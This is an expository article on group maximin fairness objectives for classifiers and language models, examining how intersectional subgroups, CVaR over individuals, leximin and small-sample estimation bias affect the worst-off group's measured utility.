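# Intersectional subgroups under objectives that maximise the worst-off group's utility

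## Group maximin and intersectional groups

Group maximin is a rule that selects the policy whose worst-off group has the highest average utility. Researchers in machine learning apply it to classifiers that assess credit or predict illness, and more recently to language models whose users disagree about what makes a good answer. The rule does not specify which groups to compare. Early work mostly compared a few broad groups, such as men and women. Intersectional groups, such as "Black women" or "disabled men over sixty", combine several characteristics and are smaller and more numerous.

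### The rule and its terms

A policy is any procedure that takes the available information about a person and returns a treatment, such as a loan decision, a diagnosis or a piece of text. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, define this precisely for language models. They fix one prompt with several candidate responses. Each user has an observable context, such as account settings, and a hidden utility between 0 and 1 for every response. The policy π assigns each context a lottery, which is a probability distribution over the responses. The group average W_g(π) is the mean utility that members of group g get from their lotteries, and the group mass is the share of the population in g.

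Group maximin is then the problem

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ W_g(\pi)$$

where 𝒢 is the group class, the whole collection of groups under comparison, which may overlap. Work on prediction usually counts losses instead of utilities, and the formula turns over. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, write it as

$$\min_{h}\ \max_{k}\ \epsilon_k(h)$$

where ε_k(h) is the average loss of model h on group k. This is the minimax form. If utility is one minus loss, the two formulas pick the same policy.

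An example from Brodkey and colleagues has two responses and two equally common groups of users. Users in the first group get utility 1 from the first response and 0 from the second, and these values are reversed for the second group. If every user must receive the same lottery, with probability q of the first response, the groups average q and 1 − q. The lower of these is highest at q = 1/2, where both groups average 0.5. A policy that uses each user's group as an input can give everyone 1. Such a policy is not always available, because using protected attributes as inputs can be illegal in credit and insurance, as Diana and colleagues point out.

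If nine in ten users in the example instead belong to the first type, and there is still a single lottery, always serving the first response maximises the overall average at 0.9 but leaves the minority with nothing. Group maximin still picks q = 1/2, which lowers the overall average to 0.5. The rule does not depend on group size, which is much of its appeal as a protection for minorities and also why the definition of the groups matters so much.

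The best-known version for language models is MaxMin-RLHF, a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a model on people's judgements of its answers. According to *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group, then trains the language model to raise the lowest group reward, and it has become the de facto framework for fairness across diverse preferences.

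The moral model for the rule is the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only where they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* gives unskilled workers as his example of the least advantaged, a far broader group than most combinations of attributes define. Like the difference principle, group maximin is a standard of distribution. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, warned against confusing his standard with the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, which selects the option with the best worst case.

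### Maximin compared with equal outcomes

In much of the literature on algorithmic fairness, the goal is roughly equal error rates across groups rather than the highest possible utility for the worst-off group. The two goals differ when one group is harder to predict than another, though both direct attention to the group with the highest error.

Suppose a model errs on 20 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B, and no available model does better on A. This model satisfies the minimax objective. Requiring equal error rates would mean raising B's error to at least 20 percent without helping A. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, call this unnecessary harm. They proved that a model with equal risk for all groups is no better for any group than their minimax model, and Diana and colleagues state the same relation for error rates.

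Suppose a model has the same error, e, on every group. Its highest group error is then also e. The minimax model has the lowest possible highest group error, so its error cannot exceed e on any group. This holds for any number of groups, whether or not they overlap, provided both models come from the same class. It concerns true group errors, which estimates from small samples may misstate. The argument also means that anyone who wants equal error across a very long list of groups must accept an error for every group at least as high as the minimax model's error on its worst-off group.

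Diana and colleagues argue that this loss is hardest to defend where nearly everyone affected is disadvantaged, as with a model that predicts which children are at risk of abuse. Making predictions worse for some of those children, without improving them for the others, takes nothing from the rich. A person who values equality for its own sake may still want to close the gap. Martinez and colleagues leave that decision to policymakers, and note that one can always start from the minimax model and degrade its performance on the better-off groups until it performs equally for all groups.

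With three or more groups, narrowing the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups can leave the worst-off group worse off. Suppose one model has group errors of 10, 20 and 30 percent and another has 15, 16 and 32 percent. The second model has a smaller gap, 17 points instead of 20, and a lower error for the second group, but its highest error is 32 percent instead of 30. It would rank higher on a measure of disparity but lower under minimax.

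Minimax fixes only the worst-off group's error, so several models may tie on it while differing for everyone else. Martinez and colleagues break ties by requiring Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other model in the class may be at least as good for every group and strictly better for at least one. Diana and colleagues instead choose the model with the lowest overall error among those that keep every group's error under a set limit. Raising the limit can improve overall accuracy but gives the worst-off group less protection.

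The label "max-min" is sometimes used for a different measure from the rule defined here. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, cite Rawls for a measure that divides the lowest group value by the highest, and Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, list it under max-min fairness. This ratio measures equality, since it improves when the best-off group loses and nobody gains, and the dominance argument therefore counts against using it as a target.

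### Where intersectionality comes from

The idea of intersectionality comes from law. Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) argued in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* that American courts considered race and sex separately, and so could miss harms to Black women that neither category captured alone.

Crenshaw's first case is *DeGraffenreid v General Motors* (1976), in which five Black women sued over a seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a layoff by seniority. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, though these women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race discrimination suit against the company. It refused to hear a claim on behalf of Black women as such because it feared creating new protected classes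 governed only by "permutation and combination". Crenshaw acknowledges that other courts disagreed and held that the statute did protect Black women.

In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters* (1983), the court did not let Moore, a Black woman, represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to prove her case from figures on Black women alone. There were so few of them that two more promotions to supervisor would have brought their share up to the expected level, and the court did not accept the shortfall as proof of discrimination. Crenshaw concluded that Moore could not have shown discrimination with a sample this small, even if she had established that qualified candidates existed.

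Crenshaw argued that the experience of Black women is more than the sum of racism and sexism, so adding up separate findings on race and on sex will not capture it. Computer scientists have mostly adopted the part of her thesis that they can express in numbers, which is that the average for women and the average for Black people can both hide a bad average for Black women.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a toy example. Half the population is Black and half white, half are men and half women, and the two attributes are independent. A classifier accepts all Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. Every group defined by race alone or gender alone has an acceptance rate of 50 percent, but Black women and white men have a rate of zero. If acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, the minimum that group maximin tries to raise is 0.5 when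 groups are defined by race or gender alone, and 0 when they are defined by both together.

Ghosh and colleagues examined a model that predicts who passes the American bar examination, and computed how often it wrongly predicted failure for candidates who had passed. This error rate was 0.6 percent for women and 1.7 percent for men, and 2.6 percent for nonwhite candidates and 1.0 percent for white candidates. When they crossed gender with four racial categories, the rate was 1.5 percent for white men, 3.9 percent for Black women and 6.5 percent for Black men, the highest of any group. Crossing the attributes accounts for only part of the change, because the race-only figures merge Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates into one group. A separate figure for Black candidates would already have shown a rate between 3.9 and 6.5 percent. Measurement is also needed to identify the worst-off combination,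 which in this case was Black men.

### Counting the groups

An attribute is a recorded characteristic of a person, such as gender or age band. Attributes define three sorts of group. A marginal group fixes the value of one attribute and ignores the rest, such as all women or everyone under thirty. A cell fixes the value of every attribute, so each person is in exactly one cell. A conjunction fixes the values of one or more attributes and leaves any others free, so it is a union of cells. Marginal groups and cells are the two extreme kinds of conjunction. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset (2018)* uses a compact notation for conjunctions. With four yes-or-no attributes, the string X1X0 stands for everyone who has the second attribute and lacks the fourth. This conjunction contains four cells because two attributes are free.

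Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, count all three, under the names independent, intersectional and gerrymandering groups. With d binary attributes there are 2d marginal groups and 2^d cells. In a conjunction, each attribute can take either value or be left free, which gives 3^d conjunctions. One of these leaves every attribute free and is therefore the whole population, so there are 3^d − 1 proper conjunctions.

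| Binary attributes | Marginal groups | Cells | Proper conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 26 |
| 6 | 12 | 64 | 728 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 59,048 |

With two attributes, the conjunctions are the marginal groups and the cells, which is how Gohar and Cheng describe them. With three or more, that description omits some conjunctions. For example, when age is the third attribute, "Black women of any age" is neither a marginal group nor a cell.

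The term "2^d groups" means different things in different papers. Yang and colleagues mean cells. Kearns and colleagues use 2^d for the number of protected groups under a Facebook policy that protected any conjunction of protected attributes. Their figure matches the number of ways to choose which attributes enter the conjunction, ignoring their values. Brodkey and colleagues start from K groups that may overlap in any way, and their 2^K is the largest possible number of membership patterns. If the list contains both "men" and "women" as a binary attribute, at least half of those patterns can never occur. In what follows, 2^d always means the number of cells for d binary attributes.

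Few attributes are binary in practice. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, work through a case for a European fairness audit with six attributes: three binary ones, a gender attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. The number of cells is

2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592.

The same attributes yield only 30 marginal groups but 14,039 proper conjunctions. Some cells will be empty or nearly empty, since one of the binary attributes, being non-white, overlaps with ethnic background. Himmelreich and colleagues still think their figure may be too low, because there are more ethnic groups and nationalities than they allowed for and they left out age.

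Intersectional groups create two separate difficulties for group maximin. First, a minimum over 2,592 cells is a different target from a minimum over 30 marginal groups, so the policy that is best by one standard may be poor by the other, even when every group average is known exactly. Second, each cell has too few data. An audit sample of 10,000 people, spread evenly, would put fewer than four in each cell, and real populations are far from even. More data are expensive, as Himmelreich and colleagues note, because an auditor often has to establish each person's true outcome before checking a prediction against it. The shortage also affects how well the objective can be estimated. Diana and colleagues' bound on the difference between the minimax error in the sample and in the population depends mainly on the size of the smallest group.

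## What dividing groups further does to the worst-off group's utility

Suppose a designer knows exactly what utility each person would get from each policy. This assumption removes sampling error and isolates how finer division changes the target of group maximin.

### Why the minimum cannot rise

Take a group g and split it into parts g₁ to gₙ that do not overlap, and write m for the mass of a group. Each member of g is in exactly one part, so the group's average is

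$$W_g(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m_{g_i}}{m_g}\,W_{g_i}(\pi)$$

Because the fractions are positive and add up to 1, W_g(π) is a weighted average of the parts' averages. A weighted average can't be lower than every value in it, so at least one part has an average no higher than the whole group's. If the parts' averages differ, at least one is strictly lower. Replacing g with its parts, or adding them to the group class, can therefore only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

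Dividing groups further also cannot raise the highest achievable minimum utility, even if the designer chooses a new policy to suit the new groups. Let π be the best policy for the finer groups. Its minimum over the coarser groups is at least as high as its minimum over the finer ones, and the best policy for the coarser groups has a minimum over them at least as high as π's.

Dividing groups further can lower the minimum without making anyone worse off, because under a fixed policy it changes only which averages the designer looks at. If the designer then switches to the policy that maximises the lowest average among the finer groups, that average rises or stays the same, though other people may lose. A new list of groups is guaranteed not to raise the minimum only if it subdivides the old one. Comparing people by age instead of by race could raise or lower the minimum.

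In *Fairness risk measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) build a similar property into their definition of a fairness measure. They also start from the fact that the overall loss is a weighted average of subgroup losses, and they require the measure to be convex. They argue that without convexity, splitting a population into subgroups could by itself reduce the measured risk. An organisation could then improve its score by using finer categories, without changing how it treats anyone.

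### An example with four cells

Suppose one attribute has the values A and B, and another has the values M and W. Two of the four resulting subgroups are large and two are small. The designer can choose between two policies.

| Group | Share of population | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 40% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| BW | 40% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| AW | 10% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| BM | 10% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
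| Each marginal group (A, B, M, W) | 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Group A consists of AM and AW, so its average under policy 1 is (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.82. The same calculation gives 0.82 for B, M and W. Maximin over marginal groups therefore selects policy 1, whose minimum is 0.82, compared with 0.70 under policy 2. Maximin over cells selects policy 2, because its lowest cell gets 0.70 instead of 0.50. Switching from policy 1 to policy 2 lowers the population average from 0.82 to 0.70, since 80 percent of people lose 0.2 each and 20 percent gain 0.2 each.

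Randomising between the policies does not produce a compromise. If the designer uses policy 1 with probability p, the small cells average 0.7 − 0.2p and the marginal groups average 0.7 + 0.12p. The best p is therefore still 0 under maximin over cells and 1 under maximin over marginal groups.

Policy 1 is a milder version of the classifier in Kearns and colleagues' toy example, which treated two combinations of attributes badly even though the marginal averages were equal. That is a reason to look at the cells, but it does not establish how much utility the rest of the population should give up for them. Maximin over cells would also choose a policy that gave everyone a utility of 0.51 over policy 1, although this would lower the population average by 0.31 and raise utility in the small cells by only 0.01.

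### From cells to individuals

If the designer keeps dividing until each group contains one person, each group's average is that person's utility. Group maximin then becomes maximin over individuals, and the minimum is as low as any division can make it. In some applications, the rule also stops being useful. Suppose a correct prediction is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Any model that makes a definite prediction for each person and gets at least one wrong has an individual minimum of 0, so a model that makes one mistake ties with a model that makes a million.

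The finest groups in most classes are cells, which are much coarser than individuals. Every conjunction is a union of cells, so its average utility cannot be lower than that of its worst-off cell. If a class contains all the cells, one of them therefore always has the lowest average. With ten binary attributes, the 1,024 cells alone determine the maximin policy, and adding the other 58,024 conjunctions to the objective does not protect those groups any further.

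This changes if the designer sets a minimum group size. In the four-cell example, a floor of 15 percent would exclude AW and BM. The lowest remaining average under policy 1 would be 0.82, for the marginal groups, and group maximin would pick policy 1 again. A larger group can lower the minimum only if at least one of its cells is below the floor, since otherwise one of those cells has an average at least as low as the group's. People in an excluded cell are still partly protected by the larger groups they belong to, but their losses affect those groups' averages only in proportion to their share of each group.

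### How a tiny group can decide the policy

Suppose a cell contains 0.1 percent of the population. Its members get a utility of 0.30 under the current policy, and everyone else gets 0.80. The only policy that would help the cell raises its utility to 0.31 and lowers everyone else's to 0.60. Maximin over cells requires switching to that policy.

In a population of one million, 1,000 people gain 0.01 each, a total of 10 units of utility. The other 999,000 people lose 0.2 each, a total of 199,800. The rule would allow even larger losses, as long as nobody else fell below 0.31.

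This result depends on the choice of groups. If the designer merges the cell into a group with 5 percent of the population, whose other members all get 0.80 under the current policy, the merged group averages 0.79 under that policy and about 0.59 under the alternative. Group maximin then keeps the current policy, and the 1,000 people who decided the policy for everyone as a separate group have almost no influence on it.

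Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, acknowledge that these objectives are open to the same criticisms as Rawls, including the charge of extreme risk aversion. They also mention the economist John Harsanyi's alternative, utilitarianism with diminishing returns. A designer could, for instance, add up the square roots of people's utilities, so that a gain of 0.01 counts for more at 0.30 than at 0.80. This rule favours the worse-off, but it would still reject the trade in the example, because the majority's loss measured this way would be more than 13,000 times the cell's gain.

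*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, explains losses in overall performance differently, saying that max-min fairness requires similar utility across groups, which may noticeably reduce overall accuracy. Group maximin does not require similar utility, and in the example the groups end up at 0.31 and 0.60. The loss occurs because no gain to other people, however large, can make up for a loss to the worst-off group. The relaxed rule of Diana and colleagues, which minimises overall error subject to a limit on group error, avoids the problem here. If the designer only required every cell to get at least 0.30, the current policy would meet the requirement and have the higher average.

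### When no policy can help the worst-off group

Suppose the worst-off cell gets 0.30 under every available policy. All policies that leave every other cell with at least 0.30 have the same minimum, so group maximin cannot rank them. Finer division makes such ties more likely, because one cell that no available policy can help is enough to cause one.

Take three groups of equal size, the first of which is stuck at 0.30.

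| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Martinez and colleagues break ties by Pareto efficiency, which eliminates only R. Choosing the highest overall average selects Q. Leximin (lexicographic maximin) compares the lowest group averages first, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on. It selects P because P's second-lowest average is 0.50 and Q's is 0.40.

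Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, apply this ordering to machine learning. They ask why a designer who cares about the most disadvantaged should abandon that goal after fixing the error of only one group out of many. Their definition works with errors and proceeds in steps. Let L₍ⱼ₎(h) be the j-th highest group error of model h, and let H₍₀₎ be the set of all available models. Then

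$$\gamma_j=\min_{h\in H_{(j-1)}}L_{(j)}(h)$$

and H₍ⱼ₎ is the set of models in H₍ⱼ₋₁₎ that achieve γⱼ. The first step is the ordinary minimax problem, and each later step chooses among the models that survived the one before. The positions refer to rank and not to particular groups, so the group with the second-highest error may differ from one model to another.

An exact ordering of this kind is very sensitive to small inaccuracies in the calculation. Diana and colleagues show this with two models and three groups. The first model has errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on the three groups. The second has an error slightly above 0.5, say 0.502, on the first group, 0 on the second and 0.5 on the third. The exact solution uses only the first model, because any use of the second raises the highest error above 0.5.

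If an optimisation routine stops at a highest error of 0.501, an even mixture of the two models becomes acceptable, with errors of 0.501, 0.25 and 0.25. The second-highest error falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but the lowest rises from 0 to 0.25. A discrepancy of 0.001 in the first step has changed the third group's error by 0.25. This effect does not shrink with the discrepancy, so greater precision does not remove it. Diana and colleagues therefore change the definition of an approximate solution. They accept a model if it passes the sequence of steps for some set of small allowances, instead of requiring every error to be close to its value in the exact solution.

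Under leximin, unlike plain maximin, adding larger groups can change which policy is selected even when the group class already contains every cell. Suppose AW and BM each make up 40 percent of the population, and AM and BW each make up 10 percent. AW's average utility is fixed at 0.30. Policy S gives 0.70 to each of the other three cells, while policy T gives 0.90 to AM and BW but 0.60 to BM. Leximin over the cells selects S, because the second-lowest average is 0.70 under S and 0.60 under T. If the designer adds the marginal groups, the second-lowest average belongs to A and W, at 0.38 under S and 0.42 under T, so leximin selects T.

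Leximin does not prevent tiny groups from dominating. After it has maximised the worst-off cell's utility, it gives the next worst-off cell absolute priority over all better-off cells, and that cell may also hold only 0.1 percent of the population.

### Counting every large enough subset as a group

So far, the groups have been defined by recorded attributes. Suppose instead that every subset containing at least a share α of the population counts as a group, whether or not its members have anything in common. The lowest group average then equals the average utility of the worst-off α share of the population.

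To prove this, let S be the worst-off share α of the population, ranked by utility. S has mass α, so it counts as a group, and the minimum is no higher than its average. Let T be any other group with mass of at least α. If T is larger than α, removing its best-off members until α remains cannot raise its average. Those who remain, ranked from lowest to highest, are each at least as well off as the person in the same position in S, so the average in T is no lower than the average in S. In a small population, the boundary of S may fall partway through a person, who then counts fractionally in S.

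The corresponding average for losses is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance. It is the average loss in the worst α share of cases. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives the guarantee in this form: any subgroup with a share of at least α has an average loss no greater than the CVaR, and this holds however the losses are distributed. In utilities, the formula is

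$$\max_t\left\{t-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t-U)_+\big]\right\}$$

where U is the utility of a randomly chosen person and (x)₊ means x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The best t is the utility at the edge of the worst-off α share. People above t contribute nothing to the second term.

With α at 50 percent, the worst-off half under policy 1 in the four-cell example consists of 20 percent of the population at 0.5 and 30 percent at 0.9, for an average of 0.74. Each marginal group also contains half the population but averages 0.82, because none includes everyone at 0.5. Policy 2 gives 0.70, so the rule still picks policy 1. The two policies tie at α = 40 percent, and for any smaller α the rule picks policy 2.

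The threshold matters even more in the example of the tiny cell. If α is 0.1 percent, the cell alone determines the outcome, and everyone else loses 0.2. Once α exceeds 0.105 percent, the worst-off share includes enough other people for their losses to outweigh the cell's gain, so the rule keeps the current policy.

At α = 100 percent the objective is the population average, and as α approaches 0 it becomes maximin over individuals. Williamson and Menon describe a similar range for named groups. They average the losses of the worst-off groups, and the range runs from Rawls's maximin principle to Harsanyi's principle of the average. Their α runs the opposite way, so a higher value puts more emphasis on the worst-off. If every group has equal weight, their objective is the average loss of the k worst-off groups.

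CVaR over people is practical when there are many intersectional groups. If the worst-off 5 percent of people average at least 0.6, so does every intersectional group with at least 5 percent of the population, and the designer does not need to list the groups or record anyone's attributes. The guarantee for named groups may be weaker than necessary, since the worst-off 5 percent may not resemble any of them.

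### Protecting groups without knowing who belongs to them

Hashimoto and colleagues helped introduce this approach to machine learning. They assumed that the population contains several groups, but that the designer doesn't know how many there are or who belongs to them. The designer needs only a lower bound, α_min, on the smallest group's share of the population. They also worried that the problem would grow over time, as poorly served users leave and the next model learns from even fewer of them.

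Hashimoto and colleagues minimised the loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a set chi-squared divergence of the original, rather than CVaR itself. The divergence is at most (1/α_min − 1)², or 81 if the smallest group may be 10 percent of the population. The permitted reweightings include every group at least that large, so the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the loss of each such group. CVaR depends on how far losses exceed a cutoff, whereas this objective squares the excess and so gives the most extreme losses more weight. For α_min up to one half, it is at least as pessimistic as CVaR.

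The researchers tested the method on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American and Standard American English, with feedback from 1,000 online workers. For African-American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users willing to continue rose from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. The researchers used the workers' survey answers to simulate who would stay, and did not follow real users over time.

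The upper limit is close to the true figure when people in the same group have similar losses. It can be far too high when a group with a low average loss contains a few people with very high losses, because the method concentrates on those people. Hashimoto and colleagues considered their approach unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, where the minority it protects may not have suffered historical discrimination. They also pointed out that an adversary can plant high-loss cases that look just like a minority.

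Later work has tried to separate groups that a model serves badly from people who were merely unlucky. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of error for every person. After the fact, the worst-off 10 percent are the people it got wrong, and their error rate is 100 percent, but no group has a higher expected loss than any other. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, therefore average over chance outcomes for people with the same features before finding the worst-off share. They prove that, when only the mix of features changes, the highest expected loss among subpopulations with a share of at least α is the CVaR of these averaged losses.

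Duchi and colleagues' method assumes that people with the same features face the same chances whichever group they belong to. They note that this assumption can fail when predicting reoffending if the data omit income or location, and they extend the method to allow for such gaps. A designer who thinks considering every subset is too broad can restrict the comparison to chosen features, such as geographic location. If those features were race and gender, the worst-off share would consist of whole race-gender combinations and at most part of one more.

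Another difficulty is that CVaR ignores everyone above the cutoff, so policies can tie, as they do under group maximin. In *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, Martinez, Bertran and colleagues protect any subgroup above a minimum size and require that the model not harm the rest of the population unnecessarily. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) proposes an objective with the same purpose for federated learning, in which the training data stay with many separate holders.

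Martinez and colleagues also found that if the minimum group size is too small, random guessing can be the only minimax solution. Suppose the best available model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly for 10 percent of people. If any 10 percent can count as a group, the model's worst group error is 100 percent, while a coin toss has an expected error of 50 percent for everyone. The coin toss is therefore the minimax choice, even though it raises the overall error from 10 to 50 percent.

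Some other methods look for the disadvantaged more directly, by training an initial model and using the people it misclassifies as a stand-in for the worst-off group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey that describes this approach, reports that some studies found that better worst-case performance also improved measures of equality between demographic groups, while others found that it did not necessarily do so. Recorded attributes can still help where they exist. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) divided applicants in a nursery admissions dataset by their family's financial status and controlled CVaR separately within each of the two groups, which protects the worst-off applicants in both.

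## Why the measured minimum is too low when groups are small

A designer has to estimate each group's average utility from a sample, and the lowest estimate is the measured minimum. On average, it is lower than the true minimum, even when each group's estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated samples. The gap widens as groups become smaller and more numerous, so it is a particular problem for intersectional groups.

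### Why taking the minimum selects for bad luck

Suppose two groups both have a true average of 0.70, and sampling error makes each group's estimate either 0.65 or 0.75, with equal probability and independently of the other. Each estimate is unbiased, but the lower of the two has an expected value of 0.675. It is 0.75 only when both estimates are high, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0.65 otherwise.

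The general proof is short. Write Ŵ_g for the estimate of group g's average, and let w be the group that is truly worst off. The lowest estimate can never be higher than the estimate for w, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_g \hat W_g\Big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\hat W_w\big]\ =\ W_w\ =\ \min_g W_g$$

The proof holds even if the groups differ in size or overlap. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves the mirror-image result for the highest of several estimates and shows when the bias disappears. For a minimum, the bias disappears only if the truly worst-off group has the lowest estimate in every possible sample. If several groups tie for worst off, their estimates must also tie in every sample.

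### How large the bias is

Suppose a sample of N people divides evenly into m cells, and let s be the standard deviation of individual utilities within a cell. Each cell has N/m people, so the standard error of its average is s√(m/N). If all the cells have the same true average and the estimates are roughly normal, the bias is this standard error multiplied by the expected minimum of m draws from a standard normal distribution. For large m, that expected minimum is about −√(2 ln m), which gives

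$$\text{bias}\ \approx\ -\,s\,\sqrt{2\ln m}\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}$$

More cells increase the bias in two ways. They create more chances of an unlucky sample (the logarithmic factor) and leave fewer people in each cell (the factor √(m/N)). The smaller cell size matters more. Going from 4 cells to 1,024 multiplies √m by 16 but only slightly more than doubles the logarithmic factor.

The formula overstates the bias at moderate m, because the expected minimum approaches −√(2 ln m) slowly. The table below therefore uses more exact values and gives the formula's result for comparison. The sample has 10,000 people, s is 0.25 and every cell has a true average of 0.70.

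| Cells | People per cell | Standard error | Expected minimum, in standard errors | Expected measured minimum | By the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.005 | −1.03 | 0.695 | 0.69 |
| 32 | about 312 | 0.014 | −2.07 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 1,024 | about 10 | 0.080 | −3.25 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

In the last row, each cell has about 10,000 / 1,024 = 9.8 people. The standard error is 0.25 / √9.8, or about 0.08, and 3.25 standard errors is about 0.26. The measured minimum is therefore about 0.70 − 0.26 = 0.44, although no cell is worse off than any other. The normal approximation is rough with ten people per cell. If most utilities are high and a few are very low, the measured minimum tends to be even lower.

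Getting the bias down to 0.01 with 1,024 cells would take about 6,600 people in each cell, or nearly 6.8 million in all.

The measured minimum is most biased when all cells have the same true average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this for the maximum of several noisy estimates. When all the true values are equal, any amount by which the expected maximum exceeds the common value is bias, and this bias shrinks sharply once the best option is well ahead of the others. The same is true of a minimum. If one of the 1,024 cells had a true average of 0.30, five standard errors below the rest, the measured minimum would average just under 0.30, with almost no bias. Sampling error is therefore more likely to make it look as if there is a badly served group when there isn't one than to exaggerate how badly such a group is doing.

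Real groups also differ in size, and a few small ones can produce most of the bias. Suppose one group has 9,900 people, ten others have 10 people each, and the true average is again 0.70 in every group. The measured minimum averages about 0.58, much lower than the 0.67 for 32 groups of equal size, even though there are fewer groups.

Adding conjunctions to a class that already contains every cell does not increase the bias, because one of the cells always has the lowest sample average, just as one always has the lowest true average. This holds as long as the designer counts every cell that has anyone in it.

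In the extreme case of a cell with one person, a model's measured accuracy is either 1 or 0, as Himmelreich and colleagues note. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being right about each person. If the sample contains 20 cells with one person each, there is an 88 percent chance that the model gets at least one of them wrong, which makes the measured minimum 0. A cell with nobody in the sample has no estimate, so a group that fares very badly can also go unnoticed.

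### Three errors that are easy to confuse

The bias described so far is the difference between the measured minimum and the true minimum, which is not the same as the error in the estimate for the group that comes out lowest. Suppose that one of the 1,024 cells has a true average of 0.60 and the rest have 0.70. The measured minimum still averages about 0.44. The cell at 0.60 has the lowest estimate in only about 3 percent of samples, so the lowest estimate nearly always belongs to a cell at 0.70.

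In a typical sample, the measured minimum is 0.16 below the true minimum but 0.26 below the true average of the cell it came from. The larger error is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize was worth. Simon and Simon (2013), in *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap*, define it as the expected difference between an extreme estimate and the true mean of whatever produced that estimate. Their definition covers every rank, so leximin, which also compares the second-lowest average and those after it, is exposed to the same problem at each step.

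Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the two errors in their work on experiments where a firm tests several versions of something and adopts the one with the best result. Their identity carries over to the minimum. If ĝ is the group with the lowest estimate, then

$$\hat W_{\hat g}-W_{\hat g}\;=\;\Big(\hat W_{\hat g}-\min_g W_g\Big)\;-\;\Big(W_{\hat g}-\min_g W_g\Big)$$

In the example this is −0.26 = −0.16 − 0.10. The 0.10 is how much better off the named group is than the truly worst-off group. Which error matters depends on the purpose. Someone judging how the policy treats the worst-off needs the true minimum, while someone deciding how much help to give the named group needs that group's own average. In their simulations, Berman and colleagues found that no single correction was best for every purpose.

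So far the sample has played no part in choosing the policy. If the designer trains the policy on the same data, a third error tends to make the utility estimates too high, because training favours policies that happen to do well on that sample. Van Hasselt describes an artificial problem on which a classifier's actual error rate was 50 percent, but the estimated error was 41.7 percent when researchers tried various settings and reported the best result.

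On its training data, a group maximin policy has the score

$$\max_\pi\,\min_g\,\hat W_g(\pi)$$

Taking the minimum over groups biases the measured score downward, while choosing the policy that maximises that score on the same data biases it upward, and either effect can be larger. A model that memorises every answer in its training data has a measured minimum accuracy of 1 on those data, however badly it serves some groups in the population. Testing the policy on a fresh sample removes the upward bias but not the downward bias, which appears in any finite sample.

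### Measures of disparity are biased too

Audits often report how much results differ between groups instead of the lowest group's result. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six measures of this difference, including the gap between the highest and lowest group, their ratio, and the variance across groups, and found that all six were biased upwards. The gap, for example, is too large because it is calculated by subtracting a minimum that is too low from a maximum that is too high.

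Lum and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups. The groups' true performance was evenly spaced between a lower limit that they varied and 0.9. They ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. Every measure overstated the true disparity, and the bias grew with the number of groups. It appeared even when the lower limit was 0.9, which made all the groups equal.

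For the variance, they could derive the size of the bias exactly. If Y_k is the measured performance of group k, μ_k its true performance and σ_k its standard error, then with K groups

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y)\big]=\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2$$

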